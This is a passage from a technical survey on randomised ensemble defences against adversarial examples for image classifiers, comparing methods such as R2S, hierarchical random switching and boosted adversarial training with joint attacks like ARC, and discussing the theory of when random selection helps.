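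In the adversarial tests, the attacker picked one network from the set at random and built examples against it, and all three networks then classified those examples together. One of the attacks was AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks that needs no manual tuning. Against it, the better of the two searched sets classified 57.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 49.7% for the three DARTS copies.

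The searched set's lead over the DARTS copies seems to have come from individually stronger members rather than from structural variety. Under attack, a single member of the searched set kept 37.6% accuracy and a single DARTS copy kept 30.0%. Adding the other two networks raised accuracy by about 20 points in both cases. Under PGD, three copies of an architecture from ENAS, another search method, reached 86.6%, slightly outperforming both searched sets. Percentage-point gains from different starting levels are only a rough guide, but nothing in these CIFAR-10 figures suggests that different designs shared many fewer weaknesses than random restarts did.

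### A library of hand-designed architectures

Better evidence for structural variety comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*. They built their library without architecture search, using 17 established architectures, from the small AlexNet to several DenseNets, and included versions trained to tolerate three levels of random noise in the input. For each input, the system draws one, two or three models, varying both architecture and noise level, and adds up their outputs.

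Qin and colleagues tested the role of architecture by replacing the library with one of similar size made up only of WideResNets, a wider variant of ResNet. These models differed only in noise level and training method. The system became easier to attack, and under targeted attacks it could be more vulnerable than an ordinary fixed ensemble. Drawing six to eight models at a time instead of one to three also weakened the system. Qin and colleagues explain that large draws resemble one another, so an example built against one draw is more likely to work against the next.

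Under untargeted attacks, the varied library was generally about as robust as a fixed ensemble of noise-trained models, or more so, but under targeted attacks it was sometimes less robust. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because networks of different designs, when trained on the same data, still learn similar directions from one class towards another. If they are right, adding more architectures trained on the same images will not remove the problem.

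Another result supports the same conclusion. In the untargeted tests, an attacker who had only half the library, and attacked that half as an ordinary ensemble, did about as well as one who knew the whole library and saw each draw. With PGD, the attacker with half the library did better. Perturbations built on half the architectures evidently transferred to the others. The tests also probably understate what the best-informed attacker could achieve, because he followed the gradient of a fresh draw at each step instead of averaging over the library.

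### Switching between subnetworks of one random network

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, found a more economical source of models than a library of separately trained networks. They start with a network whose weights θ are random and never train those weights. Instead, they search for a mask m, a list of 0s and 1s that keeps some weights and switches off the rest. The search solves

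min over m of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(m ⊙ θ, xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with at most k ones in m.

Here ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. The inner maximisation is a PGD attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the mask. This is adversarial training applied to the pattern of connections, and in that sense it is a form of architecture search. On CIFAR-10, masks that keep between 5% and 40% of the weights gave networks roughly as robust as a conventionally trained one.

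Fu and colleagues then noticed that adversarial examples transfer poorly between subnetworks that keep different proportions of the weights. Their defence, Random RST Switch (R2S), picks one of six masks with equal probability for each input. The masks keep 5%, 7%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the weights. The table compares the accuracy (%) of R2S with that of an adversarially trained network of the same base architecture, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

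| Attack | ResNet-18, trained | ResNet-18, R2S | WideResNet-32, trained | WideResNet-32, R2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.9 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 50.2 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 67.6 |
| PGD on the average gradient of all six | – | 57.6 | – | 65.0 |
| PGD on the combined output of all six | – | 59.1 | – | 62.1 |
| AutoAttack | 46.4 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 56.1 |

In the plain PGD test, the attacker also picks one of the six subnetworks with equal probability, so it usually attacks a different subnetwork from the one that classifies the image. R2S then leads adversarial training by 14 to 15 points. Under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test and therefore the more relevant one, the lead falls to about six points. To get this lead, R2S gives up about four points of accuracy on ordinary images.

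Stronger attacks might shrink the lead further. Fu and colleagues built both of their whole-pool attacks on 20-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack, and they did their work before Dbouk and Shanbhag published ARC, an attack designed for randomised ensembles.

### Adding more architectures to the subnetworks

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks*, extended this approach to several architectures. Their library has 40 subnetworks, ten from each of two ResNets and two WideResNets, and each set of ten keeps between 7% and 70% of the weights. For each input, the system chooses at random which of the four architectures to use, then draws one or two subnetworks from each chosen architecture. It adds up the outputs of these subnetworks, of which there can be up to eight.

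Their transfer tests help separate the effect of the mask from that of the architecture. A ResNet-18 subnetwork correctly classified about 46% of the examples built directly against it. It correctly classified 65.5% to 69.9% of examples built for other ResNet-18 subnetworks, 66.5% to 73.6% of those built for ResNet-34 subnetworks, and 66.9% to 70.9% of those built for WideResNet-38 subnetworks. Changing the mask therefore provided most of the protection, and changing the architecture as well added at most a few percentage points. For WideResNet-32 subnetworks, it added more, between 2 and 9 points.

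These rates also explain the plain PGD result for R2S. If the attacker's subnetwork matches the defender's one time in six, and accuracy is 46% on a match and about 68% otherwise, the expected accuracy is about 64%, almost exactly what Fu and colleagues measured. The test therefore mainly measures how well examples built for one subnetwork transfer to the others, rather than how well an attack designed against all six would work.

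Against PGD with gradients averaged over the library, Peng and colleagues report 67.7% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for R2S on WideResNet-32. Their system was also more accurate on unaltered images (87.0% against 82.3%), as one would expect when a system combines several networks' predictions. Accuracy under attack was 78% of accuracy on unaltered images for their system and 79% for R2S. The three-point lead may therefore come entirely from combining predictions, not from the greater structural variety.

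The number of possible draws can also be misleading. Peng and colleagues choose up to two subnetworks from each of four groups of ten, which gives nearly ten million combinations of only 40 networks. If one perturbation makes all 40 favour the same wrong label, every combination will return that label.

### Multiplying paths by switching parts

Another way to get many models from few parts is to switch sections of a network. In *Block Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) train several networks of the same design from different starting weights and cut each one near the top. They discard the upper sections and connect the lower ones, as parallel channels, to one new upper section. After a short second round of training, the new section can process the output of any channel. For each input, the system activates one channel at random.

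With five channels, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 21.0% of the time on MNIST digits and 22.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% for an ordinary network. With nine channels, the rate fell to 12.1%. These rates are close to 1/5 and 1/9, the rates we would expect if each perturbation almost always fooled only one channel.

The attack may have been too economical to do more, since its smallest perturbations transfer poorly, as Zhou and colleagues found.

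In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) divide a network into N blocks, give each block M interchangeable channels, and randomly choose one channel per block for each input. This gives M^N complete paths, so two blocks of 10 channels give 100 paths and two blocks of 30 give 900.

The method trains the blocks from the bottom up. It first trains M complete networks and keeps only the lowest block of each, with its weights frozen. It then trains M versions of the next block while switching at random among the frozen versions below, so that each new version learns to work with all of them. Repeating this up to the top block takes about M × N training runs for N blocks, instead of M^N.

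The largest version lost half a percentage point of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. At a budget of 8/255, targeted PGD succeeded 51% of the time against hierarchical random switching and every time against dropout, random pruning and added noise. Averaging the gradient over ten draws made little difference. However, all these attacks were targeted, which makes them harder to carry out than untargeted ones.

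### Why M^N paths are not M^N independent models

If the paths were independent, and no perturbation fooled more than one of them, the attacker's success rate would be 1 in M^N. A supplementary experiment shows how far the real rate exceeds this. Wang and colleagues compared models with one, two and three blocks, each with five channels, so that all three had the same number of weights. With one block, the system chooses among five complete, separately trained networks. They attacked the models with a version of PGD that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss.

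| Blocks | Paths | Success if no two paths shared a weakness | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 16.4% | 46.7% | 85.5% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 25 | 4% | 10.0% | 35.6% | 81.2% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 125 | 0.8% | 13.1% | 33.7% | 65.9% | 74.9% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, one perturbation fooled five separate networks 85.5% of the time on average, far above the 22% in the block-switching test. Larger perturbations probably explain much of the gap. The Carlini-Wagner examples in the block-switching test had an average L2 size of 0.69, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 size of about 1.7 on images of this size.

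Going from 5 to 125 paths lowered the attacker's success rate by about 20 points, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by four points. Recombining parts brought some benefit for the same storage, though an attacker who averaged the gradient over enough draws might undo part of it.

The benefit falls far short of the number of paths because the paths share weights. In a model with two blocks of ten channels, each lower channel belongs to ten of the hundred paths. If a perturbation makes one lower channel produce the features of a dog from a picture of a cat, all ten paths through that channel are likely to fail, because all ten upper channels have learned to classify those features as a dog. The attacker then succeeds 10% of the time instead of 1%, and needs to mislead only ten lower channels, rather than a hundred unrelated networks, to defeat all hundred paths.

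The position of the cut matters too. In the main experiments, the lower block contained all the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, and the upper block had only the last layers. A hundred paths therefore amounted to ten ways of extracting features, each combined with ten ways of classifying them. Raising the number of paths from 100 to 900 increased the share of PGD attacks that failed from 61% to 70%, averaged over several attack budgets.

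The same caution applies to a supernet. Subnetworks can share weights without all failing together, since the R2S subnetworks share one set of random weights and still resist many of one another's adversarial examples. But counting the subnetworks in a supernet is almost no help in judging how many different weaknesses they have. A defender has to measure that by attacking them, first one at a time and then jointly.

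### Training, storage and checking

The search itself now accounts for a small part of the computation. Early architecture searches took 2,000 to 3,000 days on a single graphics processor, according to figures that Shu and colleagues collected. Their own supernet-based search took about a fifth of a day. The defender must still train the selected networks, and adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, according to an estimate that Fu and colleagues cite. Adversarially training a library of 40 separate networks would take 40 times as much computation as training one.

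Hierarchical random switching gets its 900 paths from 60 training runs, half of which train only the upper block, and it stores 30 copies of every layer. R2S stores one set of random weights and six masks. Fu and colleagues put the extra storage for masks at about 3% of the network. That figure fits a single mask, which needs one bit for each 32-bit weight, so six uncompressed masks would add nearly 19%. This is still far less than storing five more networks. The same random weights can serve other classification tasks with new masks, but each mask requires its own adversarial search.

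The defender also needs computation to check that the models differ. To measure transfer in both directions between 40 networks, he has to build 40 sets of adversarial examples and run 1,560 tests. Those tests cover only attacks built for one network at a time. Testing an attack on the whole library requires gradients from all 40 networks at every step, and the defender has to repeat that test whenever he replaces a network.

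## The view that one perturbation can defeat the whole pool

Critics of random selection argue that an attacker who knows every model in a finite pool can combine them in a single objective and search for one perturbation that fools them all. If the attacker finds one, it does not matter which model the defender draws.

Song and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 against a scheme that, like MTDeep, picks one of three to six models at random and assumes that the attacker knows them all. They wrote that with so few models, it is "not impossible" for an attacker to construct an example that misleads every one. They were introducing a rival system, which runs several newly trained models on each input, and they did not report trying to construct such an example. How much the objection matters depends on how often such examples exist and how easily an attacker can find them.

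### A joint attack in the two-model game

In the earlier game with models A and B, choosing either model with equal probability limited attacks a and b to a 55% success rate. A joint attack c, built for both models, would undo most of that protection if it fooled A 85% of the time and B 75% of the time.

| What answers | Attack a | Attack b | Joint attack c | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 90% | 30% | 85% | 90% |
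| Model B alone | 20% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Even draw of A or B | 55% | 55% | 80% | 80% |
| Best mix (A for one input in twelve) | 26% | 76% | 76% | 76% |

If the defender draws A with probability p, attack c succeeds at a rate of 0.85p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 + 0.1p. Attack b still succeeds at a rate of 0.8 − 0.5p. The two rates are equal at p = 1/12, where both are about 76%. Randomising now lowers the attacker's success rate by about four points compared with using B alone, down from 25 points before attack c existed.

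Attack a fools model A more often than attack c does, and attack b fools model B more often than c does, so a test that runs only the best attack on each model would miss c. Whatever probabilities the defender chooses, c succeeds at least 75% of the time, which is its rate on the model it fools least. If c fooled both models at least 80% of the time, the defender would gain nothing by randomising.

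Hiding the probabilities would not help either. An attacker who uses c five times in six and b the rest of the time succeeds about 76% of the time against either A or B, so his success rate does not depend on how the defender mixes them.

### One perturbation against five photograph classifiers

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, measured how well a joint attack works on five downloaded ImageNet networks (two ResNets, two VGGs and a DenseNet). They chose 100 images that all five classified correctly. The attacker knew all five networks and could add any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.8, which is too small to see in a photograph.

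Their attack minimises a weighted sum of losses, one for each network:

Σᵢ pᵢ · max{2(σ(zᵢ) − ½), 0},

where zᵢ is the logit of the correct label minus the highest other logit, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight pᵢ is the probability that the defender draws network i. A network's term falls to zero as soon as the network errs, so the search then concentrates on the networks that still give the right answer.

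| Attack | Average accuracy of the five networks | Images on which at least one network stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack built for one network | 70.2% | 99% |
| Attack on the five networks' averaged outputs | 26.2% | 55% |
| One joint perturbation per image | 16.2% | 36% |

The middle column also gives the expected accuracy when the defender picks a network uniformly at random. A defender who tested the pool only with single-network attacks would conclude that random selection keeps 70% accuracy, but a joint perturbation reduces it to 16%. On 64 of the 100 images, one perturbation fooled all five networks, so no choice of selection probabilities would have helped on those images.

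Perdomo and Singer then let the attacker randomise too. After each round, their program gave more weight to the networks that had still classified the image correctly and looked for a new perturbation. The final attack chose at random among the perturbations from 30 rounds. Against this attack, the network that did best on a given image was right 24% of the time on average, down from 36%.

Attacking the averaged outputs worked less well, and Perdomo and Singer use linear classifiers to explain why. A network that already misclassifies the input still contributes to the average gradient and can pull the search in a useless direction. One very confident mistake can also outweigh several correct answers, so fooling the average does not mean fooling most of the networks. Part of the gap may simply come from the number of gradient steps, since the joint attack took 40 and the standard settings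 of the attack on the average use five.

These were ordinary networks without adversarial training, and they included two pairs of closely related networks. The test confirms the objection for pools of undefended, well-known networks, the kind MTDeep used in its main ImageNet experiment. It did not cover pools of robust networks.

### Why averaging can hide a working perturbation

Most tests of randomised defences follow an average gradient. The method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and others introduced it in 2018 for classifiers that apply a random transformation to the input, and Tramèr and colleagues describe it as the standard technique for any model with random parts. It estimates the gradient of a randomised classifier f_r from n random draws:

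∇E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f_{rⱼ}(x).

Dbouk and Shanbhag call PGD that follows the exact average over a pool "adaptive PGD". Even the exact average can lead the attack in the wrong direction.

In a simple example, an attacker can adjust one number δ in the input, where |δ| ≤ 1, and the defender picks one of two models with equal probability. The models' scores are 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ, and each model is correct whenever its score is positive. The average score is always 0.5, so its gradient with respect to δ is zero. An attacker who follows that gradient never changes δ and reports that the pool is 100% accurate. Yet δ = −1 fools the first model by lowering its score to −0.5, and δ = 1 does the same to the second. The true expected accuracy under attack is therefore 50%.

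This is a simple case of the counterexample Dbouk and Shanbhag use to prove that adaptive PGD can fail. If the attacker averages the models' losses instead of their scores, the gradients cancel only at δ = 0, so he could avoid this cancellation by starting from a random point. But random starts do not help in general.

Suppose two linear models have decision boundaries 0.8 away from an input x, in perpendicular directions, and the L2 budget is 1. An attacker can fool one model by moving x straight towards its boundary. The average gradient points halfway between the two directions, so a step of length 1 along it moves x only about 0.71 towards each boundary, and both models remain correct.

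If each model's score is its remaining distance to the boundary, the halfway perturbation also has the highest average cross-entropy loss of any within the budget, about 0.65. A perturbation aimed straight at one boundary has an average loss of only about 0.58, even though it fools that model. Even a perfect search for the highest average loss would therefore return a perturbation that fools neither model. Optimising Perdomo and Singer's objective would also give the halfway perturbation. They prove that their objective works for linear two-class models when a single perturbation can fool all of them, but no such perturbation exists in this example.

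Tramèr and colleagues had warned about this kind of error in 2020. They found that many evaluations maximise a loss that is a poor proxy for the attack's success, so the attack can fail even with a perfect optimiser.

Dbouk and Shanbhag show that the problem is general for pools of linear two-class models. At every step, adaptive PGD makes the same update as ordinary PGD would against one auxiliary classifier, whose weights are a weighted average of the pool members' weights. That classifier need not belong to the pool, so a perturbation that works against it may not fool any member.

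An attack is consistent if it finds a perturbation that lowers the pool's expected accuracy whenever one exists within the budget and all the models classify the original input correctly. Adaptive PGD is not consistent. The proof covers only linear models, so experiments are needed to establish how much the result matters for neural networks.

### How ARC works

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), which checks the pool's accuracy directly instead of relying on an average loss.

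1. Start with no perturbation and put the models in order, from the most likely to be drawn to the least likely.
2. For the next model in the order, calculate the distance ζ to its decision boundary and the direction g that reaches the boundary fastest.
3. Propose a new perturbation γ(δ + βg), which turns the current perturbation δ towards that boundary. If ζ is smaller than the budget, β is large enough to guarantee that the proposal fools this model. The factor γ scales the proposal to use the whole budget.
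4. Keep the proposal if the pool's expected accuracy is no higher than before. Otherwise, discard it and go on to the next model.

In the right-angle example, ARC moves the input directly toward one boundary and immediately lowers the expected accuracy to 50%. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so ARC treats each one as flat near the current point, takes a limited step, and repeats the procedure, 20 times in the tests on small images.

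Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC is consistent for linear two-class models, which guarantees that it finds some working perturbation. ARC may not find the one that fools the most models, because it considers the models one at a time and keeps what has worked so far.

### ARC's results against a boosted pool

The main target was a defence that Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proposed in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). They train one network adversarially, then train a second on adversarial examples made for the first, so that it handles the inputs that defeat the first. The defender picks one of the two at random for each input. Dbouk and Shanbhag call the method boosted adversarial training.

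They rebuilt this defence with several architectures and datasets. In each case, they chose the selection probabilities that gave the best accuracy under adaptive PGD, so they drew the first network about 90% of the time. The table compares the pool's accuracy, in per cent, with that of its first network alone, for an L∞ budget of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet) and an L2 budget of 128/255. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

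| Dataset and network | L∞: one network, PGD | L∞: pool, adaptive PGD | L∞: pool, ARC | L2: one network, PGD | L2: pool, adaptive PGD | L2: pool, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 | 66.4 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 65.9 |
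| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 | 69.9 | 71.5 | 63.0 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 | 34.6 | 41.9 | 28.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 | 47.6 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

The pool looks better than the single network in all 16 comparisons under adaptive PGD, but it is worse in all 16 under ARC. The choice of attack changes the pool's measured accuracy by 14 to 20 points for L∞ perturbations and 4 to 15 points for L2.

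The comparison is slightly unfair to the pool, because ARC is also a little stronger than PGD against a single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag report ARC results for single networks in an appendix, using ResNet-20 on the three small-image datasets and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. When both the pool and the single network are attacked with ARC, the single network leads by 3 to 6 points under the L2 budget. Under the L∞ budget, it leads by less than two points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while the pool leads on SVHN, with 52.0% against 49.0%. Even with this correction, the defence brings no dependable gain, whereas adaptive PGD had suggested a gain of 15 points for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

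The second network is the weakness. It resists perturbations built for the first, but its accuracy falls to about zero when an attacker targets it directly. If an attacker could fool it every time without losing any success against the first network, the ResNet-20 pool would keep 0.9 × 45.7 = 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget. ARC reduced it to 40.7%, so the defender in effect loses the tenth of draws that go to the second network.

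Dbouk and Shanbhag checked whether a more careful version of adaptive PGD would have revealed this. On the same pool, adding a random start raised the measured accuracy from 61.1% to 62.8%, and ten random restarts raised it to 63.0%. More searching normally makes an attack stronger, but here it found perturbations with a higher average loss that fooled fewer networks, much as in the right-angle example. Averaging the logits instead of the losses made little difference, and the Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to the pool also did far worse than ARC.

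They also varied the selection probabilities for the CIFAR-10 pool. Under ARC, the pool was most accurate when the defender always used the first of its two networks.

The published tests of AdvMS, hierarchical random switching, and the 40-subnetwork library of Peng and colleagues used no whole-pool attack stronger than averaged gradients. Their results are therefore open to the same doubt, although ARC would not necessarily lower them as much, because none of these pools depends on one fragile model.

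### Ensembles trained to disagree

Like EI-MTD, several other defences train their networks to differ. They usually combine all the networks' answers, but the same networks could also serve as a pool for random selection. These defences have done poorly in later tests.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training. It lets all the networks favour the correct label but rewards them for spreading the remaining probability over the wrong labels in different ways. The best ADP ensemble reportedly kept 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.01.

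Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious partly because, at a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained network, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8%. The original tests had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so the attack could not cross from one side of the allowed range to the other. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Fifty steps cut it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%.

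They then added an attack that starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. After this attack, 5% of the images were still classified correctly, and a few repeats on those images reduced that to zero. These steps required only an attack that ran long enough and no new idea about ensembles.

Two other ensembles in the same re-evaluation failed for different reasons. In one, each network was trained to split the classes into two groups, with a different split for each network, so that their combined answers would work like an error-correcting code. Its reported accuracy was 57% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to below 5% by removing a numerically unstable calculation that had spoiled the gradients and by using a more persistent attack.

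The other, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks, two of which store their numbers with very low precision. PGD on the average of the three networks' outputs cut EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at the same budget. When the majority vote is wrong, at most one of the three networks can be right, so a network drawn at random would have classified at most about 34% of those altered images correctly.

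Gradient alignment loss (GAL) trains networks so that their gradients point in different directions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) reports that GAL improves accuracy against black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not have the networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag list GAL among the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, but it is not one of the thirteen in that re-evaluation. There is still good reason to test GAL with something other than adaptive PGD, because opposing gradients cancel when averaged. The training could therefore raise a randomised ensemble's measured accuracy without removing any adversarial examples. The same concern applies to EI-MTD's diversity term.

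Dbouk and Shanbhag did test a related method, TRS (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), which encourages dissimilar gradients and smoother models. They also tested ADP and DVERGE (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the latter of which trains networks to rely on different fragile features of the image. For each method, they built a pool of three ResNet-20s and drew one at random with equal probability. ARC beat adaptive PGD against all three pools, and by a wide margin against the TRS and DVERGE pools.

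The DVERGE pool shows that pairwise tests can miss an attack that fools most of a pool at once. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the examples that PGD had built for another network in the pool, which suggests very good diversity. Under adaptive PGD with a budget of 8/255, the pool's accuracy was 43.4%, about as good as that of one adversarially trained ResNet-20. ARC reduced it to 14.9%. Since the three networks were equally likely to be chosen, this means that an average of only about 0.45 of them classified each perturbed image correctly.

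### Larger pools

Defenders can reply that these tests used small pools in which at least one network had no robustness of its own. With a larger pool, the attacker must cross more decision boundaries with the same perturbation budget. Zhou and colleagues found that fooling ten networks together took a considerably larger perturbation than fooling one.

Complexity theory gives this reply some support. Perdomo and Singer prove that finding the best perturbation against a pool is NP-hard when the number of models grows with the size of the input, even if every model is linear and has only two classes. No known method solves every case of such a problem efficiently. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, reach the same conclusion by showing that attacking an even mixture of linear classifiers is equivalent to another NP-hard problem.

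The attack is hard when the attacker cannot fool every model and must choose which ones to fool. With n models and k labels, there are kⁿ possible combinations of answers, and the attacker may have to check a great many of them. He can do this in a reasonable time for a small, fixed number of linear models, and practical pools are often small.

The problem is much easier for linear two-class models when a common perturbation exists. Each model errs on one side of a flat boundary, so the perturbations that fool all of them form a single region without gaps or hollows, and gradient descent on Perdomo and Singer's objective can get as close to the best solution as the attacker likes. The hardness result therefore does not protect the pool in this case, which matters most to the critics. For neural networks, there is no guarantee that the attack will succeed or fail, but it found a common perturbation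 for 64 of the 100 photographs.

The extra computation also does little to hinder the attack in practice. Dbouk and Shanbhag ran ARC on all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images against a pool of two ResNet-20s in under four minutes on one graphics card, using a shortcut that checks only the four most promising boundaries per network. If the time grew in proportion to the pool's size, 40 such networks would take a little over an hour, or less than half a second per image. A larger pool helps mainly if it leaves fewer shared perturbations within the budget.

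### Better-trained pools

A stronger reply is to make every member robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained eight ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, using the L2 budget. Each kept about 62% accuracy when attacked alone, so none was especially vulnerable. The pool's accuracy under both ARC and adaptive PGD rose as they added networks, and the two attacks gave fairly similar results. This appears to be a real benefit of random selection, but it was small, at less than three points for all eight networks, which the defender has to train and store separately. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommend that future defences be compared with this simple pool.

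Pinot and colleagues suggest another way to enlarge a pool, which is to train each new network on adversarial examples generated against the current mixture. They propose an adaptive form of PGD to attack the whole mixture. If this attack misses perturbations that fool the mixture, the new network will not learn to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same problem in other defences, where adversarial training with a weak attack often produced less robustness than ordinary adversarial training alone.

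ARC's results do not refute the theoretical case for randomising. Pinot and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions about the attacker, that some randomised classifier does better than any given deterministic one. Meunier and colleagues later dropped those assumptions. Proving that a better randomised classifier exists does not provide a way to train it. To address this, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out in 2023 when a randomised ensemble can help and proposed a training method based on those conditions.

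Attacks have continued to improve. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) sets out two properties that an attack on a mixture of classifiers should have, effectiveness and maximality, and shows that existing attacks do not have both. Measurements made with earlier attacks, including ARC, may therefore still overestimate robust accuracy.

For small pools, a defender may be able to avoid this dependence on the latest attack. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) express the search for an attack as logical or arithmetic constraints and give them to a solver. The solver either finds a randomised attack that causes a chosen expected loss against every classifier in the pool or proves that none exists. If none exists, the defender can choose selection probabilities that keep the expected loss below that level.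 The problem is NP-hard, but their prototype solved it for several ensembles of image-classifying neural networks.

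## Do different models fail on the same perturbation?

ARC and other joint attacks can exploit only the weaknesses that a pool's models share. An attack can find a perturbation that fools several models only if one exists, and a poor attack may miss it. Supporters and critics of random selection therefore disagree mainly about how much the weaknesses of different models overlap. Theory shows how small the overlap must be for a pool to beat its best member, and experiments give some idea of how large it is in real networks.

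### The best and worst cases for a pool

For one input, the attacker's best success rate S(x) is the largest total selection probability of the models that a single allowed perturbation can fool. Suppose he can fool each of the M models separately. He can always concentrate on the model that the defender draws most often. The M probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/M, and

S(x) ≥ max αᵢ ≥ 1/M.

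If every model in a pool of M can be fooled on a given input, the attacker's best success rate falls to its minimum, 1/M, only when the defender draws the models equally often and no perturbation fools two of them. If one perturbation fools them all, the rate is 1 whatever the probabilities. For ten equally likely models, the rate can therefore range from 10% to 100%, depending on how many of them a single perturbation can fool.

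Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, describe an infinite pool for which the lower limit disappears. Their data consist of a single point, and the pool has one linear classifier for every direction. Each classifier's boundary just touches the edge of the allowed perturbations, so the attacker can fool it at only one point, which no other classifier shares. The attacker could defeat any classifier he saw in advance, but has zero chance of success against one drawn at random.

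On a whole dataset, some models will resist every allowed perturbation of some inputs. A model's risk ηᵢ is the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool it, and the pool's risk is the average of S(x), or 1 minus the pool's expected robust accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved in 2023 that the pool's risk cannot be lower than the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on, where the models are numbered from most to least robust. If three models have risks of 40%, 50% and 90%, these values are 40%, 25% and 30%, so no choice of probabilities can bring the pool's risk below 25%. Reaching 25% would require an even draw between the two stronger models and very few perturbations that fool both.

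### How a weak model can make the pool worse

Suppose an attacker can fool model A on 40% of images and model B on all of them, but no single perturbation fools both. Choosing between A and B with equal probability is still worse than using A alone. The attacker can target B on every image and succeed whenever B is chosen, so the pool's risk is 50%, against 40% for A.

Using B less often doesn't solve the problem, because any use of B gives the attacker a chance on images that A would have classified correctly. If the defender draws B for one input in ten, the attacker fools A on the 40% of images where he can and B on the rest, and succeeds 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42% of the time.

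However, the pool can never be less robust than its least robust member, so if all the members are equally robust, random selection does at least as well as any one of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that deterministic ensembles that average their models' logits lack this guarantee, but they caution that this does not make such ensembles more vulnerable in general.

### Pinot and colleagues' argument for randomising

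Pinot and colleagues gave the best-known theoretical argument for random selection in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They analyse a two-label classification game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker, who knows the classifier and the data distribution, chooses a perturbation for every input. The attacker's score is the error rate he causes minus λ times a penalty, which is either the share of inputs he alters or the average size of his perturbations. They justify the penalty by the attacker's limited resources and his wish to avoid detection.

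Pinot and colleagues proved that when neither side randomises, this game has no stable outcome, meaning that no classifier and attack are each the best response to the other. The attacker moves only inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it. This changes which class is more common near the boundary, so the defender would do better to relabel that region. Once the defender does, a different attack works better.

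They then showed how to improve on any deterministic classifier h₁. The defender finds the best attack on h₁, chooses a second classifier h₂ as the best response to that attack, and draws h₁ with a probability α greater than both λ and 1 − λ, and h₂ otherwise. Under the penalty on altered inputs, this mixture always gives the attacker a lower score than h₁ alone. A similar result holds for the penalty on size.

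A small example in the paper shows why a mixture helps. The attacker can move eight data points across the boundary of an ordinary classifier. Adversarial training protects five of these but exposes four others, so seven are exposed. A mixture leaves two of the original eight fully exposed, halves the attacker's chance on the other six, and exposes three new points half the time. The attacker's expected number of successes is therefore 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

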